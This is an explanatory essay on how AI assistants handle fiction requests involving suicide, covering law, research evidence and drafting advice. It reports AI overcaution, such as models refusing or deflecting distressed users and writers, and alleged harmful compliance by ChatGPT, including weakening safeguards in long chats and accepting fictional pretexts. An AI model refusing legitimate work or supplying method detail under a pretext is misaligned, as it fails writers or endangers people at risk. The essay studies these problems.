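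Because there are more adults than teenagers, even a fairly accurate age-prediction system could put many adults in the teen version. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system correctly identifies 95 of them but also mistakes 10% of the 900 adults for teenagers. The teen version would then have 185 users, 90 of them adults, and the adult version would include five teenagers. These numbers are invented, but any company that treats users as teenagers when it is unsure of their age will make more mistakes about adults.

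OpenAI's age prediction covers ChatGPT's consumer plans, so a writing app that uses an OpenAI model through the API needs its own way of identifying minors. ChatGPT's parental controls also don't show parents a teenager's conversations, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

### Did OpenAI loosen its rules on suicide?

In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its suicide safeguards before Adam's death. They say that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that the first Model Spec, in May 2024, required it to keep the conversation going instead. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide from its list of prohibited content and covered it with a weaker instruction to take care in risky situations.

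The October 2025 Spec has both features they describe. Its rule on self-harm appears under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations", and in discussions of mental health the assistant "should never change or quit the conversation". But the rule against enabling self-harm is at the root level, so moving it to another part of the document didn't allow the assistant to give instructions for self-harm.

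Keeping the conversation going isn't necessarily a weaker safeguard than ending it. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off someone in crisis can leave them feeling abandoned. The more serious problem is that a model told to stay with the user has more chances to comply with a harmful request, particularly when there is a story to continue. We can't tell from the written rules whether that happened to Adam, and his family's claim that the changes contributed to his death remains an allegation.

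US states have since made broader allegations. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October. The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that ChatGPT assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with states on policy.

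These cases could make a company's published rules more important in court. If OpenAI tells parents that ChatGPT won't write about suicide for a child, and ChatGPT then writes a child's farewell letter, a state could cite the letter as evidence that the company misled parents. A developer that promised less would be less exposed to that argument, which gives companies an awkward incentive to publish fewer commitments.

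### California's law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one of the first American laws on chatbots and suicide. It applies to companion chatbots, defined broadly enough to include systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish its details on their websites.

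The law doesn't define that content or distinguish depiction from method detail. Read literally, it could cover both the chapter about the schoolteacher and the medical account of his death. Legislators may have meant only content that might encourage a user's own suicide, which would fit the requirement to refer people to crisis services. Each operator has to decide how to read the law, and a cautious one might refuse to write about suicide at all.

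One of the exemptions comes close to dealing with fiction. The law does not cover a video game character that can talk only about the game, unless the character can discuss mental health or self-harm. So if a game's writers gave a chatbot character a story about surviving a suicidal crisis, the law would cover that character, even though the evidence suggests that such stories are more likely to help than harm.

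People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report the number of crisis referrals they have made to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. These reports will show how often chatbots suggest help, but not what else the chatbots wrote in the same reply.

### Offences and online safety duties in the UK

In England and Wales, it is a crime to do something that could encourage or assist another person's suicide if you intend it to have that effect. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The Online Safety Act 2023 added a similar offence of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, with a maximum of five years. Both offences apply even if no one attempts suicide or self-harm.

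The intent requirement protects most writers. A novelist who describes a method accurately to make her book realistic doesn't intend a reader to die, but someone who sends the same passage to a suicidal person to help them act could commit the offence. An AI model can't be prosecuted, and it would be hard to prove that its developer intended a particular answer to lead to a suicide.

The Online Safety Act's duties apply to companies without proof that they intended harm. Services that host other people's posts must deal with illegal suicide and self-harm content, and those that children are likely to use must also keep children away from content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide or self-injury. Instructions are listed separately, so a passage that gives them could count even if the story around it discouraged suicide. A story that depicts suicide without instructions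 or encouragement would not count.

These duties fit conversations with an AI assistant poorly. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and for services where users see what others have posted. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, says it also covers chatbots that search the web or let users share what they generate, but a chatbot that does neither could fall outside it. The teacher's chapter might therefore come under the Act once the novelist posted it on a fiction website, but not while she and the chatbot were writing it. In February 2026 the government announced it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

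## Does a fictional frame make method detail safer to give?

A fictional frame makes it more likely that the requester is a writer, but it doesn't make method detail harder to use. If assistants give that detail to anyone who mentions a story, the frame becomes weaker evidence that the requester is a writer, because people who want the detail for themselves have a reason to mention one. The best objections to caution are mostly about depicting suicide and self-harm, which an assistant can allow while withholding method detail.

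### Three views of the frame

People who think the fictional frame lowers the risk argue that most people who ask for a story want a story, so an assistant that treats a novelist as a danger to herself will usually be wrong. Anthropic advises Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message. This suggests something similar, since most people who ask about a schoolteacher in a novel are presumably writing one.

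Others think a fictional frame doesn't make method detail any safer, because a description accurate enough to satisfy a doctor gives readers the same usable information in a novel as in a manual.

OpenAI has adopted a general version of this view. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write that the company used to train its models to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. They gave one such model, o3, two requests for exactly the same information about pyrotechnics. It fully answered one and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

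Their alternative is to judge the answer instead of the person. During training, each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for safety. The model's reward is the two scores multiplied together, so it is highest when the answer is as helpful as it can safely be. In an invented example, a chapter with full method detail might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A good chapter without the detail might score 0.8 and 1, for a reward of 0.8.

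The researchers tested this training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and the models more helpful overall. The topics they list include crime, erotic content, hate speech and private data, but not self-harm, so the results are only indirect evidence about suicide. Their rule that the model should disengage when a user states a clear intent to cause harm makes sense for someone planning a bombing, but it would be wrong for someone who says they want to die.

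A third group thinks a fictional frame should make an assistant more careful, because it can hide the user's intent. The suicidal writer whom Saltz and Leibowicz mention used a pretext, and the Raine family alleges that their son did too. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, an article about the lawsuit, attributes part of the problem to OpenAI's decision in February 2025 to relax its safeguards on role-play and fictional scenarios. Anyone can say they are writing fiction, and the claim is hard to check. But the frame is unlikely to raise the risk in every case, because a novelist would then be more worrying than someone who asks for a method outright.

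People who argue over whether a fictional frame raises or lowers the risk are disagreeing about the person asking, while those who call the frame irrelevant are making a claim about the content. Even if nearly everyone who used the frame were a writer, the method detail would be just as dangerous to the few who were not, and to any writers who were suicidal.

A story could affect how someone responds to the method detail in it. Some of the hospital patients Biddle and colleagues interviewed avoided personal accounts because these made suicide feel too real, so a scene full of fear and regret might deter a reader. A sympathetic character might have the opposite effect. Neither makes the detail less accurate, and the requester can ask for it again without the story.

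### How much does the frame reveal about the requester?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant receives 1,000 requests for a method, none framed as fiction. People at risk send 200 of them (20%), and students, worried relatives and others send the remaining 800. Suppose people at risk also send one framed request for every ten unframed ones, while everyone else sends as many framed requests as unframed ones. People at risk then send 20 framed requests and everyone else sends 800, so about 2.4% of the 820 framed requests come from people at risk.

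In that case the frame is good evidence that a requester is not at risk, since the share of requests from people at risk has fallen from 20% to 2.4%. But suppose people learn that mentioning a story is enough to get an answer, and those at risk start to use the frame half as often as others do. They then send 100 of the 900 framed requests, or about 11%.

| How often people at risk use the frame, compared with others | Framed requests from people at risk | Framed requests from others | Share from people at risk |
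|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as often | 20 | 800 | 2.4% |
| Half as often | 100 | 800 | 11.1% |
| Equally often | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Twice as often | 400 | 800 | 33.3% |

The fictional frame is reassuring in the top two rows, uninformative in the third, and a warning sign in the last. Whether an assistant should treat it as reassuring or as a warning sign therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured.

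That number also depends on what the assistant does. The writers in the example behave the same way in every row, and the novelist's request could be identical in each. Only the number of other people with a reason to send it changes. When the share rises from 2.4% to 11.1%, five times as many people at risk receive the detail.

People can learn from the assistant itself which frames work. The Raines allege that this happened with ChatGPT, and *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case from interviews. A participant who used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance had been thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual. ChatGPT deflected and offered to talk about fiction instead, which the participant found insulting. Nothing about the prayer was dangerous, but the reply still taught the participant that ChatGPT would accept a fictional frame after deflecting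 a sincere question.

If an assistant withholds method detail whether or not a request is framed as fiction, nobody can get that detail by pretending to write a novel. The assistant can then take a novelist at her word and write her chapter without the detail.

Someone who has shared ten chapters of a novel has given much better evidence that she is writing one than someone who mentions a novel in passing. But even proof of the novel wouldn't show that she is safe, because some writers are at risk.

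Some researchers want intent to affect the answer. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models with sets of prompts that keep the task the same but change the apparent purpose, which can be harmless, ambiguous or malicious. It calls for full help when the purpose is harmless, limited help when it is ambiguous, and refusal or redirection when an answer would directly support harm. A story about suicide is usually harmless, but a request for a working method inside it is ambiguous at best, so even by this standard the novelist would get only part of what she asked for.

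### What is accurate detail worth to a scene?

The expected harm from giving method detail depends on the share of requesters who are at risk and on how often the detail leads to a death. We have to compare that harm with what writers would lose without the detail. The share of requesters at risk isn't enough to decide the question alone, because almost any useful information will reach somebody who might misuse it.

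Suppose, again purely for illustration, that one extra person dies for every 1,000 people at risk who receive method detail. If 2.4% of framed requests come from people at risk, that is one extra death for every 41,000 requests, 40,000 of them from people not at risk. At 11.1%, it is one for every 9,000 requests, 8,000 of them from people not at risk. Nobody knows the true rate. If it were one in 100,000, the 2.4% share would mean one extra death for every 4 million people not at risk.

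So even if the rate is low, giving the detail to every writer would be justified only if it helped each of them substantially. It usually doesn't, since few readers can tell whether an account of a method is accurate. Tolstoy and Woolf needed only a few lines for their characters' deaths.

Method information is available elsewhere, as people who favour answering often point out. This lowers the expected harm of giving the detail, but it also makes withholding it less of a burden on a novelist, who can look elsewhere too. A day's delay would lose her a day of work, but it may be long enough for the urge to act to pass in someone who is in crisis.

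The same comparison, however, supports writing the rest of the chapter. The teacher's last week, the phone call and the winter afterwards are most of what the novelist wants, and they contain nothing that she or her readers could use as instructions. Refusing to write them would deprive her of a great deal to prevent a much less certain harm.

### Does research on imitation apply to an assistant's answer?

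The research on imitation mostly measures what happens when many people encounter the same finished report or programme. An assistant gives an unfinished text to one person who asked for it, so we can't apply a figure from that research, such as the 13% rise after celebrity suicides, to the novelist.

In an invented example, a country has 100 suicides a month, 10 million people read about a celebrity's death, and suicides rise by 13%. That is 13 extra deaths, or about one for every 770,000 readers. The effect on an average reader is tiny, but it matters because there are so many readers. Searching for a method is much more common among people with a history of self-harm, so although each answer from an assistant reaches fewer people, they may be at much higher risk.

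| Finding | Does it apply to the requester? | Does it apply to the audience of a finished story? |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides rose after celebrities' suicides | Hardly, because it depends on fame and heavy coverage | Partly, if readers become attached to a character |
| Deaths by the method a celebrity used rose more | In direction perhaps, but not in size | Supports leaving out the method |
| A how-to book changed the methods some readers used | Yes, since they were private readers who wanted instructions | Only if the story contains instructions |
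| Patients used what they had found online in later attempts | Yes, this is the closest match | Hardly |
| Suicides did not clearly rise after routine news reports | Weak evidence that the theme alone is safe | Weak evidence that the theme alone is safe |
| Recovery stories slightly reduced suicidal thoughts in vulnerable people | Probably, since individuals read or watched them | Yes, for similar stories |
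| Suicides more often rose after reports that called a suicide inevitable | Unknown | Supports care about the meaning of a death |

The findings on method detail apply best to someone who asks an AI assistant for methods. They come from research on a how-to book and on people who searched for instructions, and neither depends on a story. Findings about fame, heavy coverage and a hit television series apply least. Findings on routine reporting and recovery stories give no sign that reading about suicide is dangerous in itself, so they support care about method detail but not about suicide as a theme.

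The message that a suicide was inevitable is about neither method nor theme, but it could matter as much to the novelist's readers as any detail. An assistant can help her tell the story without that message, so refusing to write the chapter would be a poor response.

The biggest difference between an assistant and the media studied in older research is that users can ask follow-up questions. They can ask an assistant to fill the gaps in a vague passage, which readers of a published novel can't ask of its author. The assistant may also become less careful as the conversation goes on. Saltz and Leibowicz report that OpenAI found its safeguards weakened over long conversations. They also contrast search engines, which answer one query at a time, with chatbots, which people can bond with and confide in before, during and after a crisis.

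Method detail is more dangerous in a conversation than on a page, because the requester can ask the assistant to adapt and correct it. Suicide as a theme may be less dangerous in a conversation, because an assistant helping a novelist write about a teacher's last week can ask the novelist how she is.

The evidence on fiction is arguably thin, and the best of it concerns a single television series. That is a strong reason not to restrict stories about suicide, but a weaker reason to supply method detail, because the case for withholding that detail doesn't depend on studies of fiction.

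Suicides overall did not measurably rise after the how-to book came out, and no study has followed people who got method detail from an assistant. Withholding that detail is therefore a precaution, supported by evidence that people use such information and by the fact that writers seldom need it.

### Are adults entitled to the information?

The argument from autonomy, which is older than chatbots, is that adults may think and talk about their own deaths, and that a company should not decide what they can know. UnHerd (2025) describes an early internet forum where people contemplating suicide supported one another and often discussed methods in detail. The forum's defenders considered it a rare place for candid talk about a taboo subject, and thought it paternalistic to suppress such speech between adults. Critics thought it helped people harm themselves, and said the later forums made suicide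 seem normal.

The defenders had a point about candour. Many people never tell a professional that they are suicidal, and a place where they can say so without alarming anyone is valuable. According to UnHerd, about 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, so if it refused to discuss suicide at all, it would turn away far more people than any forum ever reached. Their objection is therefore a strong argument against banning suicide as a theme.

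Respect for autonomy is a weaker argument against withholding instructions. An adult can discuss suicide freely without being given a working method, and one who is refused the method can still look for it. The argument is also strongest when a wish is settled, and suicidal wishes are often brief and ambivalent. Some people, such as those with a terminal illness, do have settled wishes. But an assistant can't reliably tell who they are, and neither could the publisher of the how-to book, which also reached people with no sign of serious physical illness.

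The argument from autonomy doesn't support a special rule for fiction either, because an adult's right to the information, if there is one, doesn't depend on whether it is for a novel.

Techdirt (2025) raised a related concern about privacy, arguing that reasonable demands to hold OpenAI accountable for Adam Raine's death had an unwelcome result when the company announced that it would monitor conversations and report some to the police. The objection is important but needs correcting in the case of suicide. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer threats against other people to the police but was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. Altman announced an exception for teenagers the following month. PC Gamer reports that if a user under 18 is having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI will try to contact the parents and, if it can't reach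 them, the authorities.

Techdirt's concern supports judging the answer instead of the person. An assistant that gives method detail only to genuine novelists has to examine people's conversations, histories or identities to find out who is genuine. If it gives the detail to nobody, it has much less need to check. It should still respond to signs of distress, but it can do that based on what the person has said.

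### Does caution restrict artists?

Writers complain that assistants are too cautious. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), a study of comedians who tried AI writing tools, reports that moderation got in the way of their work and limited the subjects they could write about. One comedian who wrote dark material said the model had stopped producing it because the model seemed to be treating him as suicidal. Another argued that the tools needed less filtering because "a writer is going to moderate themselves" and would not use anything bad.

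A novelist can protect her readers by cutting a scene that goes too far, but by then she has already read any method detail she requested. Having read it hardly matters with a tasteless joke, though it can with a suicide method.

On OpenAI's community forum, users have called for an adult mode and complained that the models refuse fiction the company's policy allows. One 46-year-old user wrote that the filters interfered with fiction based on real experience. Another said they had used ChatGPT to write for their mental health, not for money, and could no longer do so. The posts aren't specifically about suicide, and satisfied users have less reason to post. But the posts describe a real loss, and filters triggered by subject matter will keep causing it.

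Refusals can arguably also help writers sometimes. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) explores whether an assistant might usefully turn down even innocuous requests, so that writers think about how much they rely on it. In the study, 22 creative writers saw refusals that explained the limits of AI, called the request inappropriate, or suggested something other than AI. The idea has some appeal for writers who want to depend less on a tool, but it is a poor defence of refusing a whole subject, because writers can already choose to work without an assistant and a blanket refusal removes the option of using one for that subject.

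OpenAI's exception for adult fiction has drawn sharper criticism from Joshua Pederson, who teaches moral philosophy at Boston University, in a *Los Angeles Times* opinion piece, *Sam Altman's terrible reason for letting ChatGPT talk to teens about suicide* (2025). He argues that Altman uses "freedom" to mean little more than deregulation, and that this is not worth risking children's lives for. He adds that a writer whose first impulse is to ask ChatGPT "probably shouldn't be writing a book about suicide".

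The remark about writers is unconvincing. Novelists have long asked doctors, librarians and friends for help, and consulting a machine first doesn't show that someone has nothing to write about. Pederson also treats the exception as a danger to teenagers, although Altman offered it only to adults and announced a ban for teenagers in the same post. Finally, Pederson doesn't distinguish a story that depicts a suicide from one that explains how to carry it out, though doing so would answer most of his concern.

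Pederson's argument about enforcement is stronger. The exception protects teenagers only if OpenAI knows which users are teenagers, and he thinks similar efforts on social media have been woefully inadequate. PC Gamer also doubted that a system that guesses age from behaviour would be reliable. These doubts are a good reason not to let age or a fictional frame decide whether someone gets method detail, but a weaker reason to deny adults a story that contains none.

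Altman defends the exception by arguing that adults should have a lot of freedom within broad limits that society sets. Vaishnavi J, who used to lead youth policy at Meta and now advises companies on youth safety, gives him some support in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025). She doesn't discuss the exception for fiction, but she credits OpenAI with being unusually candid about the conflict between safety, freedom and privacy. Her own concern is how a refusal feels. When her firm tested AI models for harms to young people, it found that teenagers took the tone of a refusal as a sign of whether the system was safe to confide in.

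People who want stricter safety standards and writers who want more freedom disagree more about depiction than about instructions. An expert interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2025) said that safety standards should, at a minimum, stop chatbots from explaining how to die by suicide. OpenAI's rules already forbid this. The writers mostly ask for dark subjects, real experience and adult themes, and an assistant could provide all of these without describing a method.

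### People writing about their own pain

A refusal can do the most harm when the story is about the writer, because an assistant that won't discuss suicide or self-harm may turn away someone who was beginning to talk about it.

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can itself cause psychological harm. People who have come to treat a chatbot as a safe place may experience a scripted message as rejection, and those in severe distress may be left with nobody to talk to. The paper also suggests that this harm could raise the physical risk the refusal was meant to reduce. The argument is plausible, but it is based on users' accounts, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

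Some evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Respondents rated the psychological impact of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.64, slightly on the harmful side of the midpoint, and professionals gave 4.07. Both groups thought the effect was worse in the short term than in the long term.

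The averages are close to neutral and the samples are small. The scenarios also came mainly from complaints in the news and on Reddit, which would tend to make refusals look worse than they usually are. The interviews are more informative. One user said she felt ashamed when the system told her that something she had raised was inappropriate. A professional said that someone who already felt hopeless would probably conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. But another user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, then later decided it had been right and wished he had listened earlier.

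Several participants wanted the assistant to ask what they meant before it refused. This would help a novelist whose request the assistant had misread. It would be less useful for deciding whether to give method detail, because someone who pretends to be writing a novel could also make up an answer. Asking is still valuable because it gives that person a chance to say that the chapter is about them.

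Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (*Risk and Refusal*, 2026) studied why models turn away people who disclose suicidal thoughts. They gave eight models posts from three collections, including 1,504 from a Reddit community for people with such thoughts. The posts expressed distress and were not requests for instructions. An AI judge checked whether each reply refused to engage, and whether it was risky in other ways, such as ignoring what the person had said or agreeing with a harmful belief.

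The small model Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 9.5% to 19%, and most of the others almost never did. Risky replies were much more common than refusals. On the Reddit posts, the judge flagged 18% to 64% of replies, depending on the model, mainly for not attending to what the person had disclosed.

The researchers also compared each model's internal activity on ordinary harmful requests with its activity on harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide. The difference gave them a pattern associated with refusal, which helped to explain why the models refused suicidal posts. The models may therefore treat a person in distress much as they treat someone asking for help with a crime.

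Suppressing the pattern made two of the models refuse less, but didn't reliably make their replies safer and sometimes made them riskier. Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts had a similar result. Instructions written with clinicians reduced both refusals and risky replies. They covered how to acknowledge distress, ask about immediate safety and help the person find support.

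The study used single posts and mostly small models, and none of the posts asked for fiction, so it can't show how a leading assistant would treat the novelist. It is still some evidence that an assistant can be both strict and kind. Giving less method detail and turning away fewer people are separate goals, and an assistant can follow clinicians' advice on turning away fewer people without changing how much method detail it gives. If the chapter turns out to be about the novelist's own life, she has even less use for an accurate account of the method, and it matters more that the reply responds to what she has written.

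## How can an assistant help a writer without supplying a method?

An assistant can write nearly all of the chapter about the schoolteacher and leave out only the account of how he died. Noticing when the novelist may be writing about herself is harder, because every sign of that also appears in conversations with people who are simply writing a book. When several signs appear together, the assistant can ask her whether she is writing about herself. Research gives little reason to think that asking people about suicide harms them.

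### A chapter about a brother

Suppose the novelist tells the chapter through the teacher's sister, Joan, and names the teacher Peter. The novelist wants to write about Peter's last days, the moment Joan finds out he has died, the inquest, the family's grief, and a conversation with someone who survived a suicide attempt.

A writer portraying a character's last days can draw on what families remember. *Men's Behavior and Communication in the Days Prior to a Suicide* uses interviews with relatives of men who had died. Two-thirds of the men had shown signs of major depression in their last weeks. But when relatives had noticed a change in behaviour, it was most often a better mood, a more relaxed manner, occasional aggression, or a bout of tidying up. So Peter might be good company at Sunday lunch, snap at his nephew over nothing, and mark every exercise book in the pile, and Joan might drive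 home relieved.

Peter should also be ambivalent. For *Factors related to suicide's unpredictability*, Krychiw and Ward-Ciesielski (2019) interviewed 15 people who had attempted suicide, nearly all of them women. Many had been unsure whether they wanted anyone to intervene, which affected whether they showed or hid warning signs. Most were disappointed if nobody seemed to try to intervene. Peter could ring Joan on the Tuesday, talk for ten minutes about their mother's hearing aid, and hang up. A colleague could invite him to the pub, and he could nearly go. These moments also keep his death from looking inevitable.

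Joan can learn of the death at her own front door, from two police officers, so the reader never sees where Peter died.

The inquest is the scene most likely to bring the method back in, since a coroner has to establish how someone died, but the chapter can stay with Joan. The coroner warns the family before the medical evidence, and she waits in the corridor until it is over. Then she goes back in and describes Sunday lunch to a room of strangers. In England and Wales, the coroner decides whether Peter more likely than not intended to die, but doesn't have to explain why he wanted to. Joan doesn't get the single cause she came for, which is realistic and fits WHO's advice to present the causes of suicide as complex.

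By winter, Joan has a list of things she thinks she should have seen. In *Psychiatric and Psychosocial Factors of Suicide Decedents and Survivor of Suicide Loss*, a South Korean study, most of the people who died had shown a warning sign, but only about a fifth of the bereaved had recognised one. The common signs were emotional changes (72%), changes in eating (67%) and frequent talk of death or suicide (54%). Joan's list would be unfair to her, though. *Signs of current suicidality in men*, a systematic review, found few studies that had looked for signs in advance. Many had interviewed relatives and other informants afterwards, when these people already knew the outcome.

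The survivor could be the school caretaker, who tells Joan about a night 20 years earlier: who rang, how angry he was to be found, and when he stopped being angry. He has no reason to tell her what method he used. Stories of this kind slightly reduced suicidal thoughts in vulnerable readers. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* describes one trial in which a nonfiction article of this kind had a stronger effect on people with a recent attempt.

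### When the novelist asks for more accuracy

The novelist likes the draft but says it skips the death. She asks for a page on what Peter did, in order, accurate enough for a doctor. The assistant could reply:

> I'd keep the method off the page, because any detail that would satisfy a doctor would also be exact enough to copy. We can still be accurate about how Joan hears the news. The older officer could say it plainly while she's still holding the door: "Peter has died." She asks if they're sure it's him and gives them his date of birth, as if that might help. Then she says she'll have to ring the school, because he's got a class at nine. The younger officer says somebody else can do that. Shall I go on to the call to his daughter, or stay at the door a little longer?

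The refusal takes one sentence and gives a reason that would apply to anyone, so the novelist has no suspicion to disprove. Most of the reply is new material for the scene.

Assistants don't always manage this tone. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models word their refusals, found more empathy and apology in refusals about suicide and self-harm than in those about any other kind of harm. Even so, about 40% took a negative stance towards the user or the request. Some treated the request as evidence that something was wrong with the person. A novelist would find that insulting, and a suicidal person, who might already be ashamed, could take it as confirmation.

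If the novelist asks about method again, the assistant should give the same answer, however little more she asks for. It also shouldn't tell her which of her own guesses is closest, because a series of yes-or-no answers can add up to instructions. It can help her get other details right. In England and Wales, for example, a coroner usually opens an inquest soon after the death and then adjourns it, often for months. In the meantime, the family can hold the funeral and use an interim certificate to start dealing with the estate. Few readers know this, and the novelist could write about the family's wait for the hearing.

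### Signs that the story may be about the writer

Some features of a conversation should make an assistant pay more attention to the person writing. Each has an ordinary explanation, and a good editor might ask a question about each anyway.

| What the assistant notices | An ordinary explanation | A question that doesn't accuse |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for detail the scene doesn't use | Novelists often research far more than they print | "How much of this will the reader see?" |
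| Questions about whether something would work in reality | She is afraid of a reader catching a mistake | "Is this only for Peter, or has it been on your mind too?" |
| A character who resembles her | Writers borrow from their own lives | "How much of Peter comes from you?" |
| Distress earlier in the conversation | She has had a bad week, or the subject is upsetting | "You said you'd hardly slept. How are you tonight?" |
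| Signs that she is young | She writes for teenagers, or teaches them | "Who is the story for?" |
| A request for a farewell note | Notes are a common device in fiction | "Who finds it, and what does it change for them?" |

Questions about whether a method would work in reality deserve the most attention, because a method in a novel only has to convince readers. The story doesn't need the answer, though a writer who asks may just be a perfectionist.

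A complete farewell note could be used outside the story, so the assistant should not write one in full. If the novelist shows no other signs of risk, the assistant can have Joan read the note while the reader sees only her expression and a line about the exercise books. If the novelist has also mentioned her own despair, the assistant should not write the note at all and should ask how she is.

Several weak signs together can be worth acting on. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 2% of the people who ask for such a chapter are at risk, and that each sign is three times as common among them as among everyone else. If the signs occurred independently, one would raise the chance that a requester is at risk to about 6%, two to 16%, and three to 36%. The true increase would be smaller because the signs tend to occur together. For example, a novelist drawing on the worst year of her life will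 probably both show distress and write a character like herself. Still, even a 10% chance justifies asking a question that the other 90% can answer in a few seconds.

An assistant is unlikely to do much better than this by scoring people's risk. *Suicide and Self-Harm Risk Assessment*, a review of research on adult patients, describes contradictory evidence on whether formal assessment tools can predict self-harm or suicide. Language models also have trouble with hints, which makes scoring harder. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested five models on 2,046 messages and found that several handled explicit disclosures fairly reliably, but all were poor with indirect or ambiguous ones and relied on formulaic replies. The models saw one message at a time, so they couldn't connect a hint with something the person had said earlier.

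Whole conversations are a better test. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) point out in *VERA-MH* that people may mention suicidal thoughts only in passing and after many messages. Their evaluation uses 100 simulated users and a rubric written with clinicians. It scores detecting a possible risk separately from confirming it by asking the person. However, when a conversation contains no risk, the rubric's own questions are marked as not relevant, so a chatbot would apparently lose no points for questioning every novelist about suicide.

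### Does asking about suicide put the idea in someone's head?

Researchers have not found that asking people about suicide harms them, though people often worry that it does. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled the results of 13 articles and found no significant harmful effect of asking. ("Iatrogenic" means caused by the treatment or assessment itself.) *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* covered 18 studies and found slightly fewer suicidal thoughts (by 0.13 of a standard deviation) and 29% lower odds of suicidal behaviour after exposure to questions or other material about suicide. A fall in suicidal thoughts between two measurements is reasonable evidence against serious harm, but weak evidence of benefit, because people who are at a low point when they join a study tend to improve anyway.

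Individual reactions can differ from the averages. In *The interplay between suicidal experiences, psychotic experiences and interpersonal relationships*, some people found relief in talking about such experiences in therapy, while one said that a session could ruin an otherwise good day by bringing the thoughts back. These were long conversations about painful memories rather than a single question, but an assistant should still let someone decline to go further.

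The wording of the question matters too. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* cites earlier research showing that the way doctors phrase a question biases the answer. "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" makes it easy to say no. An assistant could instead write, "Some people who write about suicide are having thoughts of it themselves. Are you?" This mentions suicide directly, lets the writer know that others have such thoughts, and doesn't favor either answer.

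In all this research, humans asked the questions, usually in clinics or studies with help close by. We don't know whether a chatbot's question has the same effect. If the novelist says no, the assistant should believe her and go back to Joan, while remembering that some people hide their thoughts.

### Keeping the conversation open

How an assistant responds to a yes matters more than the question. Judd and colleagues studied this in one open model. In July 2025, 43 clinicians and trainees played five fictional clients, each of whom disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a previous attempt, one at a time. They then rated the model's 829 replies. Nearly every reply expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but only 14% invited the client to say more.

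When a client mentioned past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the first message to 0.8% at the seventh. Because each message added a risk factor, the study can't separate the effect of growing risk from that of a longer conversation, but the client would see fewer invitations either way. As the conversation continued, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk but left less room to talk about it.

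Current assistants have a different problem when someone turns down help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined up to ten suggestions of outside help, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every chatbot recommended help at first. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash typically continued through all ten. In all five pairs of old and new versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

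Neither Gemini 3.7 Flash nor the Claude models responded satisfactorily. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its recommendation to seek outside help but asked about the user's safety in under 1% of replies after the subject changed. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help, but rarely mentioned anyone else who could help. The sooner a chatbot stopped referring users elsewhere, the more it tended to present itself as their support. Only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked what was keeping the user from seeking it.

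The answer to that question would often be useful. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 adults who had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis. A third had done so because they feared other people's judgement, and more than half had never tried a helpline. Most were satisfied with the chatbot, though people with bad experiences may have been less likely to take part. A phone number alone won't help someone with this fear much. An assistant that learns about the fear could help her word a text to one friend.

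A novelist who admits to suicidal thoughts may then ask to get back to the chapter. How far the assistant should go along with that depends on what she has said about her own state. Goel and colleagues wrote their clinical instructions in three tiers, and a similar approach would work here. If she is sad but not suicidal, the assistant can respond warmly and continue with the chapter. If she has suicidal thoughts but no intention of acting on them, it should ask about her safety and who she could talk to. It might then work with her on the caretaker's scene, but not on Peter's death, and ask again later. If she intends to act, the assistant should set the chapter aside and help her contact a crisis line, the emergency services or someone nearby, and keep talking to her while she does.

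A developer who adds a detector for suicidal writers also has to tell the model how to respond when the detector flags someone. When Goel and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini only labels for the distress in the Reddit posts, the share of its replies that were risky rose from 39% to 57%.

### Does writing about it help?

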